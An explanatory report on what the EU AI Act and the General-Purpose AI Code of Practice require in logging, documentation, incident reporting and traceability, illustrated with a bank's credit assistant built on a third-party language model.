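# What logging and traceability obligations technically require of general-purpose AI models

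## How a general-purpose model is served and where records arise

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI), entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models must document how they built them, and companies that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or lending must build automatic logging into it. Some of these companies must also monitor how their products behave after release. These duties support traceability, the ability to establish afterwards how a particular result came about.

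One company often runs the whole of an ordinary computer program and can log whatever it wants. Logging is more complicated for large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. The model usually runs on its developer's machines, other companies build products on it, and still others use those products. Each company can record part of what happens, but usually none has a record of all of it.

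### Models and systems, providers and deployers

A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that computes with them. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well. The trained model has no user interface, customer database or specific task. An AI system is the product people use, and it may combine one or more models with other software, data and tools.

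The Act assigns duties to two main roles, provider and deployer. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. These definitions come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text.

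The law regulates models separately from systems because the original 2021 proposal classified AI by the risk of its use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. The same weights can draft a birthday poem or assess a borrower. The Council and the Parliament therefore added a chapter on models during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the law as now regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities.

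Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains the division of duties by who controls a risk and who can foresee it. The developer chooses the training data and the built-in safety mechanisms. The deployer decides who uses the product, for which task and with what human checks. This seems to explain well why the law requires different records from different companies, since a company can only record what it handles. The explanation fits less well when a company trains an existing model further on its own data. Teichmann notes that such a company may itself become the provider of a new model, and that the threshold for this is still unclear.

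Supervision is divided in a similar way. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most systems that one company builds on another company's model. If the same corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office also supervises the system, with exceptions that include certain systems of financial institutions.

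### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a bank buys a credit assistant from a software vendor, and the assistant relies on a third company's language model. The third company is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. A bank that wrote its own assistant would be both provider and deployer of the system. The assistant is a high-risk system, meaning that it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act or is part of a regulated product. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals, but Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, points out that it excepts systems for detecting financial fraud. The vendor's software runs on the bank's own computers, and the model runs on the model provider's.

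A customer applies for a loan on the bank's website. The bank can record the time, an application number and every field of the form. The model provider sees none of this yet, and it will see only the fields that the assistant later copies into a request. The vendor sees nothing unless the bank sends it data.

The assistant then searches the bank's files for relevant documents, perhaps three payslips and the current lending policy. Engineers call this step retrieval. The assistant can record its search query, the documents it found, their versions and the passages it selected. The model provider receives the selected passages but cannot tell what the search missed. If the assistant retrieved last year's lending policy, the mistake will show only in the bank's records, and only if they include the policy's version.

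Next the assistant assembles a prompt, the complete text that the model will receive. It contains the vendor's standing instructions, the applicant's details, the retrieved passages and a description of the tools the model may use. The assistant sends the prompt to the model provider's programming interface (API), along with some settings and the name of a model. Both sides can record this request in full. The model name may identify one fixed version, or it may be an alias that the provider can point to a newer version at any time, so a bank that logs only an alias does not know which weights processed the application.

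The model provider's servers now generate a reply. The model provider can record the exact model version, the settings it applied, the hardware and serving software, and any filter that altered or blocked text. The bank receives only the reply and whatever details the interface returns with it, typically a request number and a count of the text processed. Even the model provider would not ordinarily store the model's intermediate calculations, because they take up too much space.

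In this example the reply contains a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs. The call here is to write a score of 612 to the application. The model cannot access the bank's database directly, so the assistant reads the call, checks it and performs the operation. The assistant can record the requested call, the result of the check and the value written to the database. The requested and written scores can differ, for example if a rule in the vendor's software caps the score. The model provider has the requested call in the model's output, but it learns what happened next only if the assistant reports the result in a later prompt.

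Finally, a loan officer opens the file, reads the score and the accompanying summary, and refuses the loan, and the applicant sees only a letter. Only the bank can record what the screen displayed, how long the officer had it open, and whether and why the officer departed from the recommendation. If the bank had granted the loan, it would have learned over the following years whether the customer repaid, which is the only direct test of the score, but the model provider would not have learned this.

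### How the model produces its text

The reply in the fourth of these exchanges, between the bank's request and the tool call, comes into being one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score for how well that token would continue the text so far. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula

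p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a stop signal or the reply reaches a length limit. This random drawing is what engineers mean by sampling.

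Suppose the text so far reads "The applicant's income is", and there are only three possible continuations: "stable" with a score of 2.0, "sufficient" with 1.5 and "low" with 0.5. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 55%, 33% and 12%. At a temperature of 0.5, they become about 71%, 26% and 4%, so the software picks "stable" more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token every time.

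A second common setting, top-p, discards unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With a share of 80% and a temperature of 1, "stable" and "sufficient" together exceed that share, so top-p drops "low" and the chances of the other two rise to about 62% and 38%.

The logged text is one of several that the model could have produced from the same prompt. The model computes each token from the text already chosen, so an early draw affects everything after it. If the software had drawn "low", the rest of the summary would probably have been quite different, and the score might have been too. A complete record of this step would therefore include the prompt, the reply, the temperature, the other sampling settings and the starting value of the random-number generator (the seed). Even with all of these,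 a second run may differ because of the hardware and serving software.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights, so the bank or its vendor can download the model and run it on the bank's own machines. The bank can then log the exact version, the seed, every setting and, if it has room to store them, the intermediate calculations. The developer sees no prompts or replies and may not know that the bank is using the model.

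Teichmann observes that the Act relaxes some duties for openly released models because their developers have given up direct control over later use. Teichmann also argues that incident reporting by the developers of the most capable models implies that they collect their own usage data. This holds when a developer serves the model through its own interface, but the developer receives no such data from downloaded copies and has to rely on what users, researchers or journalists choose to report. When a cloud company hosts the published weights and rents out access, the cloud company holds the serving records and the developer still has no access to them.

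### Log, trace, lineage and drift

A log is a time-stamped record of events that software writes automatically while a system runs. The bank and the model provider each have their own. A trace is the ordered set of log entries for a single task. In this example, it covers everything from the form to the stored score, including the retrieval, the model call and the tool call. Building a trace that spans both companies requires matching the bank's application number with the model provider's request number. If the assistant discards the request number, it may be impossible to join the two logs, even if each is good on its own.

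Lineage is the record of which data, parent models and training steps produced a given model version, and it covers the period before any customer uses the model. The bank can use the log to identify which version wrote the summary, and the model provider can use the lineage to trace where that version came from. The bank normally sees only the lineage information included in the documentation that the model provider hands over.

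Drift can refer to three kinds of change over time. The inputs may change, as when the bank starts lending to more self-employed people, whose files contain no payslips. The system's behaviour may change, as when the model provider points an alias at a new version and identical files begin to receive different scores. Performance may also change while inputs and behaviour stay roughly the same, as when a recession makes a given income a poorer guide to repayment. The bank can detect the first kind from its request logs and the second by repeatedly testing the system on fixed files. Detecting the third requires repayment data, which arrive years later and only for customers who received a loan.

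### When the duties apply

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. For the first year the Commission could not use its enforcement powers, and the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, which remain its preferred tool. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information and access to the most advanced models, fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and order a model off the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

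The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and guidance, the slow establishment of national authorities, and the extra cost to companies of complying without either. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing, by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

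The delay also has a lasting effect. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Tech Policy Press reported before the vote that critics saw this as a structural gap. If the vendor releases its credit assistant in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, the bank could use it indefinitely without the logging requirements applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The model provider might also replace the underlying model while the vendor leaves its own software untouched. The regulation does not settle whether that changes the system's design, though it may be the most common case for products built on general-purpose models.

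Three further provisions need separate treatment: Article 72 on post-market monitoring, Article 73 on reporting serious incidents, and Article 86 on the right to an explanation of certain decisions. Published accounts differ on when the first two apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a regulation tracker, lists both as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for incident reporting.

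The tracker is right on the wording of the amended Article 113, which postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These three articles are elsewhere in the Act, so they apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the amendment, gives the same date.

In practice, the central bank's dates are probably the ones that matter. Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Any credit assistant on the market today is also exempt under Article 111(2), at least until someone redesigns it after December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list incident reporting for high-risk systems among the rules authorities enforce from August 2026, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027. There seems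 to be little an authority could enforce against the bank or its vendor under these articles before then.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models: documentation and related duties | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market before 2 August 2025) |
| General-purpose models: enforcement by the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring: logging and related duties | 2 December 2027 |
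| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I): logging and related duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72, 73 and 86: monitoring, incident reports, explanations | 2 August 2026 on the wording; in practice probably with the two high-risk dates above |

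## What the AI Act requires providers to record about the model

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to describe how they made the model and to pass part of that description on to companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also keep track of serious incidents, and it is debatable how much logging that takes. These duties are in Articles 53 and 55 and Annexes XI and XII, none of which mentions logs or calls for a record of individual requests. The Act's rule on automatic logging, Article 12, covers high-risk systems such as the credit assistant, not general-purpose models.

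### Documentation for the authorities

Article 53(1)(a), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires every provider to draw up technical documentation of its model and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the training and testing process and the model's evaluation results. It stays with the provider unless the AI Office or a national authority requests it.

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation. The list on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page begins with the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It then covers the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the computing power, time and energy used in training. The entry on data matters most for lineage. Providers must give the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points,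 how they obtained, selected and cleaned the data, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and biases.

The annex requires lineage for the model as a whole. A provider could probably comply by stating that most of the text came from web crawls of certain years and explaining how it filtered them. The annex does not require an index of individual documents, saved copies of the weights from different stages of training, or a record of the order in which the model processed the data, although an investigator would want all of these when tracing a particular behaviour to its source. It does not list parent models as a separate item, but a provider that started from another company's weights could hardly describe its training process without naming the parent model. The whole list applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

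Article 53 requires evaluation results from every provider, but Annex XI mentions them only in Section 2, which applies to systemic-risk models. This most likely means that every provider must record its results, but only providers of systemic-risk models must also describe in detail the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Section 2 also covers adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and adaptations such as fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on additional data.

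The Commission can amend Annexes XI and XII through delegated acts as technology develops, so it could require more detailed lineage without a new law. It probably couldn't use that power to make providers log customers' requests, because the annexes set out what documents about the model must contain.

### Information for companies that build on the model

The vendor of the credit assistant receives a shorter document, which Article 53(1)(b) requires the model provider to prepare for companies that intend to build the model into their systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, this document includes the intended tasks, the maximum length of inputs and outputs, how the model interacts with outside software, relevant software versions, and the type and provenance of the training data. The annex leaves out computing power, design choices and evaluation results, and it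 gives the vendor no right to the model provider's serving records.

These contents are a minimum, and the information must also enable the vendor to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with its own duties under the Act. The Act does not expressly require the model provider to supply version identifiers or announce changes. A vendor that has to build logging into its product could argue that it needs to know which version of the model answered each request, since an alias in a log does not identify the weights. That argument seems reasonable, but the model provider can invoke its trade secrets. A vendor that thinks it has received too little information can complain to the European Commission under Article 89(2), using the *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*.

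### The public summary and the exemption for open models

Article 53 also requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The Commission published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a law-firm memo. This summary is the only Article 53 record that the refused loan applicant or a journalist has a right to see. It can show what kinds of material the provider used for training, but it will rarely show whether the provider used a particular document.

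Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities or the information for vendors, unless the model poses systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, a trade-press report, adds that a provider loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access also counts as making money, unless the provider does so strictly for security.

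Under the exemption, a bank that runs an open model on its own machines has no legal claim to the Annex XII information, even though it can keep the most detailed logs. If the bank instead rents access to a closed model, it can log less about each reply, but its vendor is entitled to the Annex XII information. Many developers of open models publish detailed documentation voluntarily.

### Extra duties for systemic-risk models

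The Act presumes that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also place a model in the class on other grounds. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said that a provider cannot avoid this classification by arguing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe.

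The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four more duties for these providers. They must evaluate the model and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report this information without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

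The Act's closest equivalent to a logging duty for models is the Article 55 requirement to "keep track of" information about serious incidents. The article does not specify what a provider must store before it knows that an incident has occurred, and official guidance has not filled this gap. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September (2025), covers high-risk systems under Article 73 and sets the Article 55 duty aside. The Code of Practice is therefore the most detailed account of the duty.

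### What signatories of the Code of Practice must record

The Code dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. Providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, and those that do not sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign. The Code states that it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing it does not prove that a provider complies.

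The Transparency chapter covers the documentation under Article 53, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises its three measures. Signatories complete a standard form before release, which includes the model's name and version, and keep it for ten years (Measure 1.1). They have 14 days to answer requests from companies building on the model, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay (Measure 1.2). They protect the documentation against unauthorised changes (Measure 1.3).

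*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments that apply only to systemic-risk models. Six of the measures under them directly concern records.

**Measure 3.5** requires signatories to gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects once it is on the market. It lists eleven example methods, which signatories must consider but need not all use. One is "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" of inputs and outputs, possibly using watermarks, metadata and other provenance techniques. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in generated text, can help someone recognise the model's output later, but it does not preserve the prompt that led to it. Another method is monitoring hidden chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer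 and that some providers do not show to customers. Signatories could also use other listed methods, such as user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums.

The measure is firmer about products that a signatory itself offers. If they contain the model, the signatory must monitor the model inside them. This would include a model provider's own chatbot but not the vendor's credit assistant.

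The Code also restricts logging when independent outside experts evaluate a model. The signatory must not undermine the evaluation by storing or analysing the test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. A signatory with a single logging setting for all traffic would therefore have to treat the evaluators' accounts separately.

**Measure 7.6** covers changes to the model. Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which includes its reasons for considering the systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. Possible causes include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies, access to new tools, more computing power for each answer, new kinds of use, and serious incidents or near misses. If the signatory makes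 such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Every update includes a version number, a date and a log of what changed in the report and why.

This gives the AI Office a dated history of changes, but only those important to systemic risk. The four risks that every signatory must consider are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a new version summarised self-employed applicants' income more cautiously and the bank started refusing more of them, the bank would consider the change major, but the change probably would not trigger a new Model Report. Even if it did,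 the report would go to the AI Office, and the signatory would have to publish a summary only where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires one.

Measure 9.2 requires signatories to track, document and report nine kinds of information about an incident, to the best of their knowledge. These include the dates, the harm and the people affected, the model involved, the chain of events that led to the incident, and the signatory's response. The eighth is a root-cause analysis, which must describe the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, "including the inputs used" and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. The ninth is any related pattern from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

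Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the moment the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
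| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must describe the chain of events but need not include the root-cause analysis. The signatory updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits a final report with all nine items within 60 days. If the credit assistant discriminated unlawfully against applicants and the model contributed, the 15-day limit could apply. However, the model provider might never find out, because only the bank sees who received a loan. To address this, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to search media reports, research and incident databases, and to tell companies and users how to report incidents to them.

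Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep incident documentation for at least five years from the date of the incident or the document, whichever is later. Under Measure 10.1, they keep descriptions of the model's architecture, its known integrations into AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. Neither period clearly applies to ordinary request logs. If a provider deletes prompts after 30 days and learns of an incident in the third month, the five-year period applies to what it collects from then on, but it has already deleted the original prompts.

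### Does the root-cause duty require logging?

Under recital (j) of Samwald and colleagues' introductory recitals, providers need processes to track and document relevant information before serious incidents occur, because that information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider learns of them. The wording of Article 55 is consistent with this, since tracking comes before documenting and reporting. The deadlines also support this reading, because a provider that has to describe a chain of events within two days has little time to ask the vendor and the bank for their records, and a provider that never stored prompts cannot list the inputs itself. Another recital calls for interpreting the measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

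Several points weigh against reading the measures as a general duty to log inputs. Logging is one of the examples in Measure 3.5, and Measure 9.1 only requires signatories to consider those examples when tracking incidents. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge, remove whatever other EU law requires them to remove, and may record that they do not yet have an item. They might also get the inputs from elsewhere, such as the user's chat history or the vendor's log. The chapter also covers providers that publish their weights, who could not meet a general duty to log inputs because they never receive the prompts of people who run the model themselves. Finally, the legislators wrote a logging duty for high-risk systems in Article 12, so they could have written one for general-purpose models too.

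The second reading better describes the legal minimum. Recitals guide interpretation but do not normally create duties, and it would be strange for a voluntary code to use an incident report to add a requirement that the Act left out. A provider that stores no prompts therefore does not automatically breach Article 55.

The first reading is still persuasive in practice for a provider that serves the model from its own machines. The provider promises to have appropriate processes for tracking incidents, and it would struggle to defend a process that never captures the inputs. Keeping some prompts and outputs therefore seems hard to avoid, although the Code does not specify how long to keep them or in how much detail. Keeping only the exchanges that a safety filter flagged would be a weak compromise, because the root-cause analysis must cover circumvented safeguards, and the filter would not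 have flagged an attack that fooled it.

Even complete request logs would cover only the model provider's side of an incident. Whether they can be used to establish a root cause is a separate technical question.

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Suppose the bank fine-tunes the model on its old loan files. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, an uncertainty Teichmann pointed out. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025, the company becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

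The Commission chose a relative threshold because training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. Written as a formula, with N for the parameters, D for the amount of training data and k for a constant,

C_original ≈ k · N · D_original and C_modification ≈ k · N · D_new

If fine-tuning adjusts the whole model without changing its size, k and N cancel out, and the test becomes D_new / D_original > 1/3. The company meets this test if it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer used.

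A bank will almost never modify a model enough to reach this threshold. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. A bank with 100,000 loan files of 2,000 tokens each has 200 million tokens and would need 25,000 times as many. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other models. For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, this fallback is a tenth of the ordinary threshold. Annex XI includes the training compute in the documentation for authorities, but Annex XII does not include it in the information for vendors, so a company may face the stricter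 threshold because the original provider did not disclose the figure.

A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, confirms, so it does not have to reconstruct the original model's lineage. Recital 109 of the Act gives the example of supplementing the existing technical documentation with information about the changes, including new sources of training data. The bank would document its loan files, how it selected and cleaned them, its training method and the compute it used. It would also need a copyright policy and a public summary for the new data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission considers that Article 55 should also apply, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

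Below the threshold, Article 53 does not require the bank to document anything. Any duty to record its fine-tuning has to come from the rules on the high-risk system that uses the fine-tuned model. If the bank fine-tunes through the model provider's interface and never holds the weights, it may be unclear which company modified the model. The Commission would decide this case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

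Orrick explains that a model remains the same model in law however much its original provider trains it further, and that the compute threshold applies only to other companies. Samwald and colleagues likewise accept that one model can have many versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. One model in law can therefore include several sets of weights that behave differently.

A company can also become a provider without training a model. If a developer clearly excludes the European Union from the distribution and use of its model, and a vendor builds that model into a product for the EU market, the Commission treats the vendor as the model's provider. The vendor would then have to produce the Annex XI documentation, including the provenance of the training data, which it probably could not do without the developer's help.

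### What the Commission can demand

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use the power described on its *Article 91* page to request the documentation under Articles 53 and 55 and "any additional information" necessary for assessing compliance. This could plausibly include request logs, for example if the Commission suspected that a provider had failed to report an incident. But the Commission can obtain only information that exists, and this power does not oblige a provider to keep logs.

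If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate Union-level risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with Article 53, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

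Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds listed on the European Commission's *Article 101* page include breaching the duties themselves, refusing access, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". This gives providers a slightly perverse incentive to keep no logs, since they could then truthfully say they have nothing to hand over, rather than risk a fine for handing over an incomplete set. They are safe only if having no records does not itself breach the duty to keep track of incidents, so the dispute over the root-cause analysis could affect the size of a fine.

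The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on access. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission may demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and it may inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it. Its access can match that of the provider's own employees at every level. This is far more access than a vendor or a bank can obtain, and it would allow tests that no log could replace, such as running the same prompt on the original weights with different settings.

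These provisions concern access to the model, so the Commission would presumably rely on Article 91 to obtain stored records of past use. If a provider shares information through an interface in real time or nearly so, the Commission determines the method and the duration. The regulation's only explicit reference to logging allows the Commission to require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's own access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

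A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for documents, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. The Code requires signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years, so a signatory could discard those records without breaching the Code while the Commission could still fine it over the incident.

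## What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems built on a model

Article 12 requires the vendor of the credit assistant, but not the model provider, to build automatic logging into the assistant. Other articles determine who keeps the logs and who may demand them. Most of these duties take effect with the postponed high-risk rules. Except for one kind of biometric system, the Act does not list what a log must contain. Vendors can therefore fit the log to the risk, but an authority that obtains a log may find little in it.

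### Recording events under Article 12

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The software itself must write the entries; a loan officer's typed notes would not be enough. The Act does not define an event, so an entry could record something as broad as "application scored" or as specific as each passage the system retrieved.

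The rule requires the system to be capable of logging, and the vendor complies by building in a log that works. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the vendor's instructions for use, so the bank must keep the log switched on if the instructions say to. A careful vendor would therefore include this in the instructions.

The software company Flux Point Studios takes "lifetime" to mean the period until the system goes out of service, whatever happens to supplier contracts or databases. This reading seems right, so if the vendor switches to another company's model in the third year, the assistant must still be able to log with the new model.

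Article 12(2) requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The log must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification. It must also support the vendor's post-market monitoring and the bank's own monitoring of the system. The Act's definition of a substantial modification, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, covers a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose.

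These purposes do narrow the vendor's choices. The events below are an inference from them, since the Act contains no list for credit systems.

| Purpose of the log | Events the credit assistant would plausibly need to record |
|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Scores, failed searches for documents, blocked or corrected tool calls |
| Identifying substantial modifications | Model version, changes to the vendor's instructions and scoring rules |
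| The vendor's post-market monitoring | Errors, complaints, cases in which an officer departed from the score |
| The bank's monitoring | Whatever the instructions for use tell the bank to watch |

Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a police database. The log must show when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the software version. It also omits searches that found no match, so a log that met only the minimum would not reveal when the system had wrongly failed to recognise someone.

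### Who keeps the records, and for how long

The assistant must be able to log events throughout its lifetime, but nobody has to keep every entry that long. Article 19 requires a provider to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*). The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same rule for deployers. Other laws can change the period, and data-protection law in particular may shorten it.

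For a credit-scoring system, the appropriate retention period could be much longer than six months. Customers repay over years, and the bank needs the original score to judge whether it was accurate. Banks subject to EU governance rules must also keep these logs as part of their financial-services documentation, so the retention periods in those rules may matter more than the six-month minimum.

In the example, the vendor's software runs on the bank's computers, so the logs are under the bank's control. The vendor has nothing to keep unless the bank sends it data. If the vendor hosted the assistant instead, it would probably hold most of the logs. Either way, the model provider keeps its own serving records. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not apply to those records because the model provider is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system.

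| Record | Who must keep it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Logs under the vendor's control | Vendor (Article 19) | 6 months |
| Logs under the bank's control | Bank (Article 26(6)) | 6 months, within its financial-services documentation |
| Technical documentation | Vendor (Article 18) | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
| The model provider's serving records | Nobody under these articles | None |

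The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets a ten-year retention period for documentation, starting from the system's release. Each log entry has its own, much shorter retention period. Eight months after a refusal, an investigator could therefore find a complete description of the assistant but no record of what it did with that application.

Article 21 allows a competent authority, on a reasoned request, to see the automatically generated logs under the provider's control. In the example the vendor has none, so the authority would have to ask the bank, which must cooperate with it under Article 26(12). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced a procedure for an equality body investigating discrimination to request the records through the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises such systems.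 The equality body also keeps any power it already has to ask the bank directly.

### Technical documentation and monitoring after release

The technical documentation describes the assistant in general, while the logs record individual credit applications. Point 2(c) of Annex IV requires the documentation to describe the system's architecture, including which software components depend on or pass data to which others, and the computing resources the vendor used to develop and test it. For the credit assistant, this description should show the document search, the model call, the tool call and the rule that caps the score. An investigator could use it to work out which log entries should exist.

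Other items in the annex cover software versions, changes over the system's life, and the vendor's use of models from other companies, including how it modified them. A vendor that fine-tunes the model must describe that work here, even though the fine-tuning is far too small to make the vendor the provider of a new model. Annex IV has no separate entry for the design of the log, but the documentation must demonstrate compliance with Article 12, among other requirements, so the vendor almost certainly has to describe the log. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

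Point 9 of the annex, which DATUREX reproduces, also requires the documentation to include a post-market monitoring plan. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the assistant's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the technology and its risks, and to check that the assistant still complies with the Act. All three kinds of drift could affect compliance, but the article does not specify how to measure drift, how often to test or what threshold should trigger action.

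The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for these plans. The Digital Omnibus replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to its recitals, this lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

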